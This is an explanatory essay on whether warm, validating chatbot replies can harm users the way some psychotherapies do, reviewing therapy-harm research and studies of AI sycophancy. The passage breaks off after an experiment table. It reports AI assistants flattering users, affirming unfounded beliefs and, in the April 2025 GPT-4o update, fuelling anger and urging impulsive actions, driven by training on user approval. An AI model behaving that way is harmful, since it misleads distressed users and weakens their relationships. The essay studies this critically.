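# Can warm, validating AI responses cause harm the way some therapies do?

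## What does the comparison between therapy and supportive AI involve?

Psychotherapy is the treatment of mental distress through structured conversation with a trained practitioner. Trials have shown that it works for a range of disorders, but also that some patients finish it worse than they began. *No pain, no gain revisited*, a paper on patients' good and bad experiences of treatment, estimates that this happens to 5 to 10% of adults in clinical trials. Kind intentions don't rule this out. *Adverse effects of psychotherapy* (Klatte, Strauss and colleagues, 2018) cites a list of potentially harmful interventions that includes counselling for ordinary grief as well as boot camps for young people with conduct disorder.

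An AI assistant, or chatbot, runs on a large language model, a program that generates text from patterns it has learned in a vast amount of writing. The best-known assistants, such as ChatGPT and Claude, are general-purpose and were not designed for mental health care. But people bring them troubles they might take to a therapist, and developers train them to give supportive replies. Clinicians and researchers have therefore begun to ask whether these replies can harm people in the ways that some therapies do.

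### The parts of a supportive reply

In an invented example, a student tells a chatbot that her two closest friends have not answered her since Friday. She says she feels sick about it and knows they have decided to drop her. The chatbot replies: "I'm really glad you told me this. Of course you feel hurt. And you're right, they are shutting you out. But you won't end up alone, I promise."

The opening sentence is warm. A warm manner leads the user to infer friendliness and good intent whatever the reply says, so a warm sentence can introduce unwelcome news as easily as agreement. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) relied on this separation of warmth from content to build their training data. They took 3,667 real exchanges between people and chatbots and had each reply rewritten in a warmer style with the same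 content.

To validate is to tell someone that a feeling, a belief or an action makes sense or is right. "Of course you feel hurt" validates a feeling. "You're right, they are shutting you out" validates a belief, and the only evidence for it is a few days of silence. If the student had said she would block both friends and the chatbot had called this a healthy boundary, it would have validated an action. The distinction matters because it is reasonable for someone to feel hurt when she thinks her friends have left her, but her hurt is not evidence that they have.

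The promise that she will not end up alone is reassurance. Reassurance is meant to lower anxiety by denying that a feared thing is true or will happen. Reassuring someone can mean disagreeing with them. If the chatbot had told her that her friends were probably just busy, it would have reassured her by contradicting her belief.

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with, flatter or affirm the user more than is warranted, so confirming a correct belief is not sycophancy. In the student's case, the remark about her friends is probably sycophantic, but the remark about her hurt is not. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), in *AI Chatbots and Mental Health* (2026), says that chatbots in general tend to be agreeable and flattering, and to reinforce a user's perspective rather than challenge it.

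Researchers define sycophancy differently. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study the affirmation of a user's stance when it conflicts with factual accuracy or sound judgment. They note that other work also counts emotional validation, uncritical moral endorsement and excessive praise. Social sycophancy is unwarranted affirmation of a user's actions, perspective or self-image, as distinct from agreement with a factual claim. It is harder to identify because there is no reference answer for whether, for example, the student's friends are in the wrong.

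### What counts as harm

Suppose the student feels worse a month later. Therapy researchers have several terms for that. Herzog, Lauff and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the unwanted*, complain that the field treats "side effects", "deterioration effects", "adverse events", "harm" and "mistakes" as synonyms, which confuses researchers and therapists.

It is useful to distinguish bad outcomes in therapy by their cause. Deterioration is a measured worsening of symptoms between the start and end of a treatment, whatever the cause. An adverse event is any unwanted event during or after a treatment, such as a new symptom or the loss of a job, whether or not the treatment caused it. A side effect is an adverse event caused by a correctly delivered treatment. If the therapist delivered the treatment incorrectly, the harm is a result of malpractice.

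Schermuly-Haupt, Linden and Rush (2018), in *Unwanted Events and Side Effects in Cognitive Behavior Therapy*, turn these definitions into a procedure. If a man's marriage breaks up while he is in therapy for depression, the assessor first records the break-up without judging why it happened. The assessor then decides whether the therapy contributed. If the couple had already agreed to part, the break-up stays on the record as unrelated. If sessions on standing up for himself set off the quarrels, the therapy did contribute, and the break-up counts as a side effect if the therapist followed professional standards and as malpractice otherwise. Schermuly-Haupt and colleagues argue that one advantage of this scheme is that therapists find it easier to admit harm when doing so doesn't mean admitting to bad work.

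Their checklist covers 17 kinds of unwanted event. Most are predictable, such as new symptoms or strains at work, but one entry is "very good patient therapist relationship, dependency". A bond that both parties enjoy can also be an adverse event, even though a satisfaction survey would record it as a success.

Some of these terms fit chatbots better than others. "Adverse event" carries over easily because it applies whatever the cause. "Deterioration" requires a score at the start and another at the end, and informal chatbot use produces neither. The distinction between side effect and malpractice is the hardest to apply because it depends on a professional standard for correct delivery. General-purpose chatbots have no such standard for answering a person in distress, and US regulators have not authorised any chatbot for mental health care.

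### How developers train an assistant

After its initial training, a language model can continue text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Developers train it to do so in a later phase called post-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process for ChatGPT. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to imitate ideal replies written by people or existing models. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the model writes replies to a prompt, and the training system scores them and updates the model to make high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The scores combine several reward signals, including whether a reply is correct, safe and liked by users.

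Human ratings are a common source of such scores. People compare two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one, and developers then fit a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. In the usual version, the Bradley–Terry model, each reply *y* to a prompt *x* gets a score *r(x, y)*, and the probability that raters prefer *y* to a rival *y′* is

P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)))

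Equal scores give a 50% chance either way, and a lead of 0.5 gives about 62%. Developers then adjust the assistant to earn high scores, with a penalty for straying too far from the model they started with. In the ideal case that Shapira and colleagues analyse, the new probability of each reply is proportional to

(old probability of y) × e^(β · r(x, y))

where β is the strength of the optimisation.

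To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the starting model is equally likely to tell the student she is right about her friends or to question it, and raters prefer the agreeing reply 62% of the time. Stronger optimisation, meaning a higher β, amplifies that preference. The trained assistant agrees 62% of the time with β at 1, 73% with β at 2 and 88% with β at 4.

The same training process would make an assistant more willing to question users if raters preferred replies that did so. Its effect therefore depends on what raters reward, which Shapira and colleagues measured using factual questions in which the user states a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. Agreement scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. Selecting for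 high scores made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest, which were the majority. All the questions had checkable answers, so the experiment does not show how raters treat a dispute between friends.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons a rater may prefer the wrong answer. The rater may like the reply that feels more supportive or face-saving, even without sharing the user's belief, or the rater may share that belief. They conjecture that the second problem is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply, as when a user clicks a thumbs-up button. For example, the student who is sure that her friends have dropped her would be judging whether the chatbot was right to agree with her.

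In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had said before the launch that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The company began to withdraw the update within days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users then, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

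Timing is also a problem, and better raters would not solve it. A person rates a reply within seconds or minutes of reading it, but if reassurance or agreement does harm, the harm would show over weeks, after the rating is done.

### How many people use chatbots for support

Estimates of how many people seek mental health advice from chatbots vary widely, mostly because researchers have asked different groups different questions. The best figures for young people come from *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026), a November 2025 survey of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21. It found that 19.2%, or about 8 million people nationally, had ever sought a chatbot's advice when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed. That was up from 13.1% a year earlier in a similar survey with slightly different wording. GAO also puts the share at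 nearly one-fifth. Many of these users had only experimented, with 42.8% seeking such advice at least monthly and 5.8% doing so daily or almost daily.

Estimates for adults are less settled. The National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health* (2026) reports that 22% have ever used a chatbot for mental health advice. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, a survey of 1,805 Americans aged 18 to 49 in October 2025, found that 35.2% do so every week and 5.5% regularly spend hours at it. It is odd for weekly use to exceed lifetime use by this much. The younger sample explains some of the gap, and the respondents came from a commercial online panel, whose members may well use AI more than other adults do. Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, cite another survey of US adults, by Stade and colleagues, that found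 24%. About a quarter is the safer guess for adults overall. The share may be much higher among people with an ongoing psychological condition. Rousmaniere and colleagues, whom Bernaerts and colleagues also cite, found nearly 49% in that group.

Company data give lower figures than the surveys, but the two don't conflict, because the companies counted conversations rather than people. An analysis of about a million ChatGPT conversations between May 2024 and July 2025 found that only 1.9% were about relationships and personal reflection. Anthropic, which makes Claude, found that roughly 6% of a million conversations in March and April 2026 sought personal guidance, a category that includes health and careers as well as feelings. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes and code all month and confides in it once counts fully in a survey, but only one of their many conversations counts in the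 company data.

In the survey by McBain and colleagues, 91.7% of the young people who had asked AI for mental health advice rated it somewhat or very helpful. The researchers warn that this may reflect flattery rather than good advice, and the rating doesn't distinguish between them. Because 63.3% of these users had told nobody, most of them had no one else well placed to judge the advice. Bernaerts and colleagues found a similar pattern in a small group of Belgian psychology students who used chatbots for support. Of the 42 who were or had been in therapy, 35 had not mentioned the chatbot to their therapist.

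### Three ways a supportive reply might do harm

The student's exchange could cause harm in three ways, through reassurance, validation of a belief, and the comfort of the exchange itself. For each, there are two separate questions, whether the mechanism exists in clinical practice and whether it operates when the other party is a chatbot. Evidence on the second question is recent. Greene-Sanders (2026), an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, notes that much of what is known about people's interactions with chatbots comes from short-term studies or company disclosures.

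Reassurance might relieve anxiety briefly but help maintain it. The student feels better when she is reassured, begins to doubt the reassurance an hour later and asks again, and in time she learns to ask rather than to wait and see. In Columbia Magazine's *Your Chatbot Is a Terrible Therapist. Here’s Why* (2026), the psychologist Aisha Holder says that people sometimes benefit from enduring distress and uncertainty, and that those who reach for their phones every time may miss that chance. A chatbot is available all night, whereas a friend gets tired of the question or goes to bed. But Holder considers it resourceful when students use a chatbot to clear up a factual point they would otherwise worry about incessantly. The clinical question is when reassurance stops settling a worry and starts to maintain it, and for AI one also needs to know whether chatbots give reassurance repeatedly.

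Validation might strengthen a false or harmful belief, from a mild one like the student's about her friends to a severe one like a delusion. Ragy Girgis, a Columbia psychiatrist quoted in the same article, says clinicians have long seen patients' delusions deepen after long periods online among content that affirms them. He suspects that a chatbot's personalised feedback makes the effect more powerful. He and his colleagues have no reason to think that chatbot use alone can cause psychosis, and suspect that the reported cases involve people who were already close to serious illness. Research on AI therefore needs to establish how often chatbots affirm such beliefs and whether users hold them more firmly afterwards.

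The third possibility is emotional dependence, meaning reliance on an assistant for comfort or company that the person finds hard to reduce and that displaces other support or impairs daily life. Klatte and colleagues include dependence on the therapist among the possible adverse effects of treatment, but therapy at least has appointments and, usually, an end that the therapist can prepare for. Columbia Magazine reports Holder's view that replacing other support with a chatbot is an easy trap to fall into, because a chatbot carries none of the risks of human intimacy, such as the other person laughing or losing patience. Frequent use alone does not meet the definition. If the student writes to the chatbot every night but still sees her friends, she is a heavy user, though she would be dependent if she had tried and failed to cut down and had stopped calling them.

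## Which therapies make people worse, and how is that known?

Researchers can't tell which therapies do harm from patients' progress and opinions alone. Some people who get worse in therapy would have got worse without it, and some are grateful for a treatment that harmed them.

### How many people get worse

According to reviews of trials cited in *In the Absence of Effects* (Rozental, Andersson and Carlbring, 2019), the usual estimate that 5 to 10% of patients deteriorate also holds for depression and anxiety. *Psychological Treatments That Cause Harm* (Lilienfeld, 2007) gives a higher range of about 10 to 15% for substance abuse treatment.

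These figures mean little unless we know what happens to similar people who get no therapy. The psychologist Pim Cuijpers and his colleagues have made that comparison several times by pooling randomised trials, which assign people by chance to therapy or a control group. People in control groups usually wait for treatment or get whatever care is normally available. *The effects of psychotherapies for depression on response, remission, reliable change* (Cuijpers, Karyotaki and colleagues, 2021) covered adults, and *The effects of psychological treatments of depression in children and adolescents* (Cuijpers, Karyotaki and colleagues, 2023) covered younger patients. *Is self-guided internet-based cognitive behavioural therapy (iCBT) harmful?* (Karyotaki, Kemmeren and colleagues, 2018) pooled trials of online courses that adults with depression worked through without a therapist. The courses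 taught cognitive behavioural therapy, which trains people to test unhelpful thoughts and change unhelpful habits.

| Meta-analysis | Trials | Deteriorated with treatment | Deteriorated in control groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuijpers and colleagues (2021) | 228, adults with depression | 5% | 12–13% |
| Cuijpers and colleagues (2023) | 38, children and adolescents with depression | 6% | 13% |
| Karyotaki and colleagues | 13, adults using self-guided online courses | 5.8% | 9.1% |

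In all three analyses, people who got treatment were less likely to deteriorate. An earlier one, *Negative effects of psychotherapies for adult depression* (Cuijpers, Reijnders and colleagues, 2018), estimated that treated adults had 39% of the risk that controls did, and that treating 20 people prevents one case of deterioration.

The online courses resemble chatbots in that no therapist was there to notice if users got worse. But the courses consisted of five to 11 prepared modules, while a chatbot's replies depend on what the user tells it. A low rate of harm from a fixed course therefore doesn't show that an open-ended conversation is safe.

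The comparison between groups is more reliable than the exact percentages. According to the National Elf Service, a website that summarises mental health research, only 6% of the trials that Cuijpers and colleagues considered in 2018 reported deterioration, and only three of the 18 they could use met all four quality criteria. The 2021 analysis could cover 228 trials only because the researchers estimated the rates that trial reports left out. In the online trials, 28% of treated participants and 22% of controls gave no final score, so Karyotaki and colleagues estimated the missing scores statistically. If people dropped out because they were getting worse in ways that the earlier data did not predict, the true rates are higher than the table shows, and the difference may be larger in the treated group.

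### How much worse counts as worse

A depression score can move by a few points even when the depression has not changed, because people answer the same questions a little differently on different days. Researchers usually deal with this by calculating the reliable change index, which Jacobson and Truax devised:

reliable change index = (second score − first score) / (SD × √2 × √(1 − reliability))

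SD is the standard deviation of the scores before treatment, which measures how widely people differ. Reliability, a number between 0 and 1, measures how well two measurements agree when people's condition hasn't changed. The formula includes √2 because both scores contain error. By convention, a change is reliable if the index is above 1.96 or below −1.96, because measurement error alone would produce a change that large only about 5% of the time.

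The PHQ-9, a common depression questionnaire, has a maximum score of 27, and higher scores mean worse depression. Karyotaki and colleagues give a standard deviation of 5.4 for it and a reliability of 0.84. The square root of 1 − 0.84 is 0.4, so the bottom of the fraction is 5.4 × 1.414 × 0.4, or about 3.05. Multiplying that by 1.96 gives 5.99, so a person's score has to rise by at least six points to count as deterioration. A man who starts at 14, about the average in these trials, has deteriorated if he finishes at 20 but counts as unchanged if he finishes at 19, because his index is then only 1.64.

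This threshold can mislead in both directions. Among people whose depression has not changed, measurement error will push about 2.5% over the threshold for deterioration, which is a lot when the overall rate is only 5%. But someone who really has worsened by four points will be counted as stable. *One in five, not one in 17, youth patients deteriorate during psychotherapy*, a critique of the 2023 analysis, makes this second objection. It estimates what the scores would be without measurement error, and finds that 19% of young people in therapy and 36% of controls got worse by some amount. When Karyotaki and colleagues counted any rise of a point or more, the rates similarly jumped, to 26.2% with treatment and 35.3% without. So the share of clients who get worse may be one in 20 or one in four, depending on the rule, but the share is higher among controls under either.

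A reliable change in a score may also not match the patient's own experience. *Understanding patient deterioration in psychotherapy* examined individual cases and found that patients whom the index classes as deteriorated do not necessarily feel worse, and that therapy is not necessarily to blame for the deterioration.

### Why worsening in therapy may not be worsening by therapy

People often start therapy when things are going badly, and things may keep getting worse for reasons unrelated to the therapist. If a woman seeks help as her marriage is ending and loses her job a month later, her depression score will probably rise. Comparing her scores from before and after therapy can't show whether the therapy was useless or kept her from getting even worse.

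Lilienfeld points out that counting people who got worse can also miss harm. He considers therapy harmful if a client improves but would have improved faster without it. Only a comparison with similar untreated people can reveal this, because the client's scores still improve.

Even in a good comparison, a lower rate of deterioration with therapy doesn't show that therapy harmed nobody. In Metapsy's *Can psychotherapy have negative effects?*, Cuijpers tells patients that people who deteriorate during therapy would probably have deteriorated anyway, since the rate is higher without treatment. That may be true of most of them, but it doesn't follow from the two rates. Suppose that 13 of 100 depressed people would get worse without therapy and five get worse with it. The therapy may have protected eight people and harmed nobody, or it may have protected 11 and harmed three others. A trial that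 compares only the totals will give the same result in both cases.

Lilienfeld suggests looking at the spread of outcomes as well as the average. If a treatment helps some people and harms others, their scores will spread out. But scores will also spread out if a treatment helps everyone, and some much more than others. Researchers therefore have to identify in advance which clients are likely to do badly, then test whether those clients do worse with the treatment than similar controls.

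Treatment that does nothing also does harm if it replaces treatment that would work. Rozental and colleagues classed 26.8% of 2,118 people in online therapy as non-responders because their scores had not changed reliably. Lilienfeld describes people with a disabling fear of heights who had decades of unsuitable treatment before they were cured in under three hours by exposure therapy, in which people face what they fear. He leaves such lost opportunities off his list of harms, because otherwise every treatment but the best would count as harmful. But for someone who confides in a chatbot instead of seeing a doctor, missing out on treatment could do more harm than the chatbot's replies.

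### What patients say when asked

Symptom scores don't cover every way therapy can go wrong, so some researchers ask patients directly. The share who report harm depends heavily on what they are asked. Crawford and colleagues asked 14,587 people who had used psychological services in England and Wales whether treatment had had lasting bad effects, and 5.2% said it had. In *Negative effects of psychotherapy*, Strauss, Gawlytta and colleagues (2021) asked about 20 specific bad experiences, however brief, and 56.6% of people reported at least one that they blamed on the treatment.

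Strauss and colleagues screened 5,562 adults in Germany to find people who had been in therapy during the previous six years, then interviewed 244 of them by telephone. The most common complaint was that unpleasant memories had resurfaced, which 57.8% of those interviewed reported. About two-thirds of that group attributed it to the therapy. Some of this may not be harm, because many treatments ask people to think about painful events. More worryingly, 13.1% said their ability to work had got worse, and 16.8% had felt violated by something their therapist said. But 67.7% said their depressed mood had improved.

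Most of these people thought well of their therapists. On average, 88.6% agreed with statements describing a good working relationship, even though more than half of the sample reported a bad effect of treatment. People with better relationships reported fewer bad effects, but the correlation was moderate (−0.38), and many people evidently had both a good relationship and a bad effect.

A survey without a control group can't show whether patients are right about what caused their troubles. Those who respond may also differ from those who don't. Only 65% of the eligible people Strauss and colleagues invited agreed to an interview, and Crawford's survey had a response rate of 19%. The 5.2% figure is still the more useful one for judging serious harm, because it excludes brief distress, such as a bad night after a difficult session.

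### Which treatments are on the list

In 2007, Lilienfeld published a provisional list of 12 treatments that may harm people. To be included, a treatment had to have caused lasting psychological or physical harm to clients or to others, such as their relatives, and independent teams had to have found that harm. He judged that ten of the treatments probably harmed some people and that the other two possibly did.

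Some treatments are known to cause harm because a rare and terrible event followed soon after them. Several children suffocated during "rebirthing", in which therapists wrapped them in blankets and squeezed them to imitate birth. In facilitated communication, a helper steadied the hand of an autistic child at a keyboard. The typed messages led to at least 60 accusations of sexual abuse against parents, though controlled studies showed that the helpers were unknowingly writing the messages themselves. Recovered-memory therapy, which encourages clients to search for forgotten abuse, produced false memories in some of them.

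For other treatments, the evidence came from trials. Scared Straight programmes took teenagers into prisons to frighten them away from crime. A meta-analysis of seven studies found that the visits raised the odds of offending by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7. The evidence against gentler treatments was often weaker. In one trial of gestalt therapy, which encourages people to feel and release strong emotions, 19% of patients deteriorated, compared with 5% in cognitive therapy. But 19% of those given a self-help book also deteriorated, and the trial had no untreated group. Relaxation, one of the two treatments classed as possibly harmful, sometimes brings on panic attacks in people prone to them, although it helps many others with anxiety.

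More than a decade later, Alex Williams and four other psychologists checked the statistics behind the list, which Lilienfeld had based on his own judgment of the research. According to the University of Kansas' *Study weighs evidence of psychological treatments deemed 'harmful'*, they extracted over 560 statistical results from more than 70 studies. They checked whether researchers had reported the results correctly, whether the studies were large enough to be informative, and whether the data fitted harm better than no effect or a benefit. Most of these checks had ambiguous results, but the team reached a view on several of the best-known treatments.

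| Treatment | Harm that Lilienfeld listed | What Williams and colleagues concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Critical incident stress debriefing | More symptoms of post-traumatic stress | Harm likely, and possibly substantial |
| Scared Straight | Worse conduct problems | Harm likely, and possibly substantial |
| Grief counselling after a normal bereavement | More depressive symptoms | Harm unlikely, benefit possible |
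| DARE, in which police officers teach children to refuse drugs | More use of alcohol and other substances | Harm unlikely, but no good evidence of benefit |
| Boot camps for conduct disorder | Worse conduct problems | Too little data |

A finding of "too little data" doesn't mean a treatment is safe. The method needs statistics from studies, but no trial is needed to know that suffocation is harmful. Still, the re-examination removed much of the support for the idea that many ordinary, well-meant treatments had turned out to be dangerous. Of the two treatments with the firmest evidence against them, one frightened teenagers, but the other tried to comfort people after a shock, so a treatment clearly doesn't have to be harsh to cause harm.

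### Five years of friendly counselling

The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, which gave several hundred boys an adult friend, is the case most often cited as evidence that kindness can do harm. Richard Clarke Cabot, a physician and professor of social ethics at Harvard, planned it in the 1930s to keep boys in two working-class parts of Massachusetts out of crime. *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality 72 Years* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2019) describes how the boys were chosen and assigned. Schools, churches, welfare agencies and the police suggested boys aged 5 to 13. The project took similar numbers of "difficult" and "average" boys so that taking part would not label a boy a delinquent. Psychologists matched 650 of them in pairs on 142 characteristics, and a coin toss decided which boy in each pair would have a counsellor.

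The programme called its treatment "directed friendship". Counsellors visited the boys about twice a month for an average of five and a half years. They took the boys on trips, played games with them, helped with reading and arithmetic, and advised their families. Joan McCord, a criminologist who later traced the boys as adults, writes in *Consideration of Some Effects of a Counseling Program* (1981) that the programme expected each social worker to build a close relationship with the boy. She also reports, in a description of the programme reprinted in the blog post *Although the participants liked the program, its measured outcomes were negative* (2022), that over 100 boys got medical or psychiatric attention and a quarter went to summer camp. The control group got no special services.

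Wartime shortages cut the study to 253 pairs in 1942 and ended the programme in 1945. Follow-ups in 1948 and 1956 found no effect on crime. McCord traced the men again in the late 1970s, when they were about 47, and published the first results in *A thirty-year follow-up of treatment effects* (1978). The treated men were more likely than the controls to have committed two or more crimes. They also had more symptoms of alcoholism, signs of mental illness, and heart trouble or high blood pressure. They held less prestigious jobs and were more likely to have died before 35. Yet according to NZ Skeptics' *Is Counselling Useful?* (1995), about two-thirds of the treated men thought the project had improved their lives, and most remembered their counsellors fondly.

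McCord offered several explanations. The boys may have come to depend on help that then stopped, or the programme may have raised hopes that later life disappointed. The counsellors' values may have clashed with those at home, and years of assistance may have taught the boys to see themselves as needing help. She also suggested that boys at the summer camps had encouraged each other's delinquency by bragging about it. The counsellors' friendship itself did damage if dependence was the cause, but it may have been harmless or even helpful if the camps were to blame. The study can't show which explanation is right, because the treated boys received a mixture of friendship, camps and other help.

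There is also reason to doubt how much harm the treatment did, partly because the coin toss left the groups slightly uneven. For example, the father was absent in 31% of the treated boys' homes and 23% of the controls', and the criminologist Gottfredson found small differences in the controls' favour on 19 of 20 measures. Staff also departed from the assignment rules for 48 of the original 650 boys, mostly to keep brothers in the same group.

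The difference in deaths also became less clear with time. Welsh and colleagues followed the men for 72 years after the programme and had complete information on 235 pairs. By then 220 of the treated men in these pairs and 210 of their matches had died, a ratio of 1.05 (95% confidence interval 0.99 to 1.11), so chance could explain the difference. Deaths before 40, deaths from unnatural causes and time to death were all slightly worse for the treated men, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Welsh and colleagues think the earlier mortality finding may have been a one-off. They did not retest the findings on drinking, mental illness or crime.

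The study is strong evidence that years of friendly attention can fail to help, and weaker evidence that the attention did harm. *Cures That Harm* (McCord, 2003) argues that careful planning and good execution can't guarantee that a programme is safe. That conclusion holds despite the doubts about McCord's findings, because nobody could have learned how the boys fared from their affection for their counsellors.

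### Talking it through after a disaster

Critical incident stress debriefing has a more specific aim, to prevent post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), and there is better evidence that it can backfire. As Lilienfeld describes it, a group usually meets for three or four hours within one to three days of a traumatic event. The leaders strongly encourage participants to discuss their emotions, tell them which symptoms to expect, and discourage them from leaving early.

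Lilienfeld cites a meta-analysis of randomised trials in which debriefed people had slightly more PTSD symptoms on average than others (0.11 standard deviations). Two trials with long follow-ups gave more cause for concern. In one, Bisson and colleagues (1997) randomly assigned burns patients to debriefing or to assessment alone. Thirteen months later, 26% of the debriefed patients had PTSD, compared with 9% of the others. But the debriefed patients had started with worse burns and higher symptom scores, which could account for some of the difference.

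Mayou and colleagues (2000) followed road accident victims for three years. The debriefed group had more psychiatric symptoms overall and more anxiety about travel, but not more PTSD symptoms. Among the people most troubled by memories of the accident at the start, those who were debriefed tended to stay unwell, while the others tended to recover. Lilienfeld also describes a third trial, by Sijbrandij and colleagues, which found no overall effect at two weeks, six weeks or six months. At six weeks, however, debriefed people who had been highly agitated at the start had more PTSD symptoms than similar controls. Lilienfeld rightly treats this result with caution, because the researchers picked out the subgroup after the trial and the effect appeared only once, but it is consistent with the road accident trial.

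Both trials that found long-term harm used individual sessions, so defenders of group debriefing can argue that the results don't apply to it. Even so, the trials give little reason to think that debriefing prevents PTSD, and there is some reason to think it slows recovery in people who are already very distressed.

How a single session soon after a trauma might cause harm is less certain. At least three-quarters of people who go through a trauma don't develop PTSD, so an early intervention could disrupt a natural recovery. Recalling a frightening event can reduce fear if the person stays with the memory until the fear subsides. Textbooks warn that stopping sooner can make anxiety worse, though Lilienfeld notes that there is little systematic evidence for this. A single session could bring up the memory and end before the fear subsides. Telling people which symptoms to expect might also lead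 them to treat ordinary distress as the start of an illness.

None of these mechanisms depends on the leader being kind, since a brusque leader could press people to relive the event just as well. The finding is therefore most relevant to a chatbot that urges someone to recount a recent trauma in detail, and much less to one that is simply friendly.

### How grief counselling got a bad name

The evidence that grief counselling often harms people has been discredited, although the claim seems to offer a purer example of harmful comfort. Lilienfeld listed counselling for normal bereavement as probably harmful, relying on Neimeyer (2000), who had summarised 23 randomised trials. On average, counselling helped mourners slightly, by 0.13 standard deviations. But Neimeyer also reported that 38% of clients would have been better off without it. Counselling supposedly harmed nearly half of those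 with normal grief, compared with 17% of those whose grief followed a sudden death or had lasted a long time.

In 2007, the psychologists Larson and Hoyt traced the 38% figure to an unpublished doctoral dissertation and found that the statistical method behind it was unsound. They concluded that there was no good evidence that grief counselling harms large numbers of mourners.

Figures of this kind are generally suspect because no trial can observe the same widow both with and without counselling, so nobody can count the widows who would have done better without it. Researchers have to infer the number from the scores of two different groups, and the result depends on their assumptions. Suppose counselling improved every mourner by 0.13 standard deviations. A randomly chosen uncounselled mourner would still be better off than a randomly chosen counselled one about 46% of the time, because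 mourners differ so much from each other. A harmless treatment can therefore yield an alarming percentage, although the dissertation arrived at its 38% by a different method.

Williams and colleagues concluded that grief counselling is unlikely to cause harm and may help, which supports Larson and Hoyt. Its reputation for harm has persisted despite the evidence, and in 2018 Klatte and colleagues were still citing a list of potentially harmful therapies that included it. Many people with ordinary grief may not need a counsellor, and the average benefit is small, but this doesn't show that sympathy makes them worse.

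### Warm therapists tend to get better results

Clients of more empathetic therapists tend to do better, which suggests that kindness itself does not cause the harm. Elliott and colleagues (2018) pooled 82 samples with 6,138 clients and found a correlation of 0.28 between a therapist's empathy and the client's outcome. In the same year, Flückiger and colleagues analyzed 295 studies with more than 30,000 patients and found a correlation of about the same size for the working alliance, meaning the bond between client and therapist and their agreement on goals. A correlation of 0.28 corresponds to about 8% of the variation in outcomes, which is modest, but differences between established types of therapy are often small as well.

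Research on deterioration fits this pattern. Lilienfeld reports that clients are more likely to get worse when their therapist shows little empathy and warmth. There are also signs that charismatic leaders who are confrontational and intrusive put group members at risk.

Clients' progress probably explains some of the correlation. Clients who are getting better may come to like their therapists more, and Lilienfeld notes that a weak alliance can be a by-product of a failing therapy. Researchers can't easily test this by assigning some patients to a cold therapist. But even if empathy contributes only part of the apparent benefit, these studies are hard to reconcile with the idea that warmth is generally harmful.

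These studies also don't show that pleasantness is enough. A client can have a good alliance with a therapist who asks her to do something she dreads, such as getting into a lift, because they have agreed on why she should do it. The therapists also had clinical training and a treatment plan, so a chatbot that matched only their empathetic manner might not get the same results.

### What grateful clients can and can't tell researchers

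Clients are well placed to say whether they felt respected, understood what the therapist was doing and would go back. In the survey by Strauss and colleagues, 19% of those whose therapy had ended had dropped out because they didn't expect it to succeed. An unhappy client may be about to leave, which is one reason to ask for feedback at every session instead of waiting until the end.

Clients can't observe how they would have fared without the treatment. Lilienfeld uses this to explain why most people who have been through debriefing call it helpful. Suppose a woman is debriefed after a car crash, and her distress score falls from 40 to 20 over the following months, but would have fallen to 12 without the debriefing. She is right that she feels much better, and she gives some of the credit to the people who listened to her when she was frightened. She can't tell from her own experience that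 her score would have fallen eight points further without them.

Her therapist is in much the same position. Lilienfeld suspects that harm is harder to spot when a treatment slows recovery, because the symptoms still improve, than when it makes people visibly worse. When a client does get worse, the therapist may blame the original trauma or the client's personality.

People's satisfaction with a treatment therefore doesn't show whether it works, does nothing while they recover, or even slows their recovery a little. Satisfaction isn't evidence against a treatment either, since people also like treatments that help them.

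The same applies to the young people McBain and colleagues surveyed, most of whom found AI's mental health advice helpful. Much of what upsets a 16-year-old will feel less urgent a few days later, with or without a chatbot. To learn whether the advice had any effect, researchers would have to compare those who got it with similar young people who didn't.

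## Does harm come from a warm tone or from agreement?

Warm therapists tend to get better results than cold ones, so if supportive chatbots harm people, friendliness is unlikely to be the cause. Agreeing with people who are wrong is a more plausible cause. Friendly replies often take the user's side, which makes the effects of tone and agreement hard to separate in ordinary use, but an experiment can vary one and hold the other fixed.

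### Three experiments on taking the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they have behaved badly. The forum's users had decided that the person asking was in the wrong, while GPT-4o had taken that person's side. Each participant read a reply that either approved of their imagined behaviour or agreed with the forum that it was wrong. They then wrote a message to the other person in the dispute, and rated how far they were "in the right" and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising.

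The third experiment was closer to real use. Participants recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. One version of the chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial assistants do, and the other disapproved of those actions.

In all three experiments, approval made people feel more in the right and less willing to make repairs. The table gives the difference between approval and disapproval in points on seven-point scales.

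| Experiment | Participants | What they did | Feeling "in the right" | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | 804 | Read a warm or neutral reply about an imagined dispute | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| 2b | 801 | Read a neutral reply, supposedly from a person or from an AI | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| 3 | 800 | Discussed a real conflict in a live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

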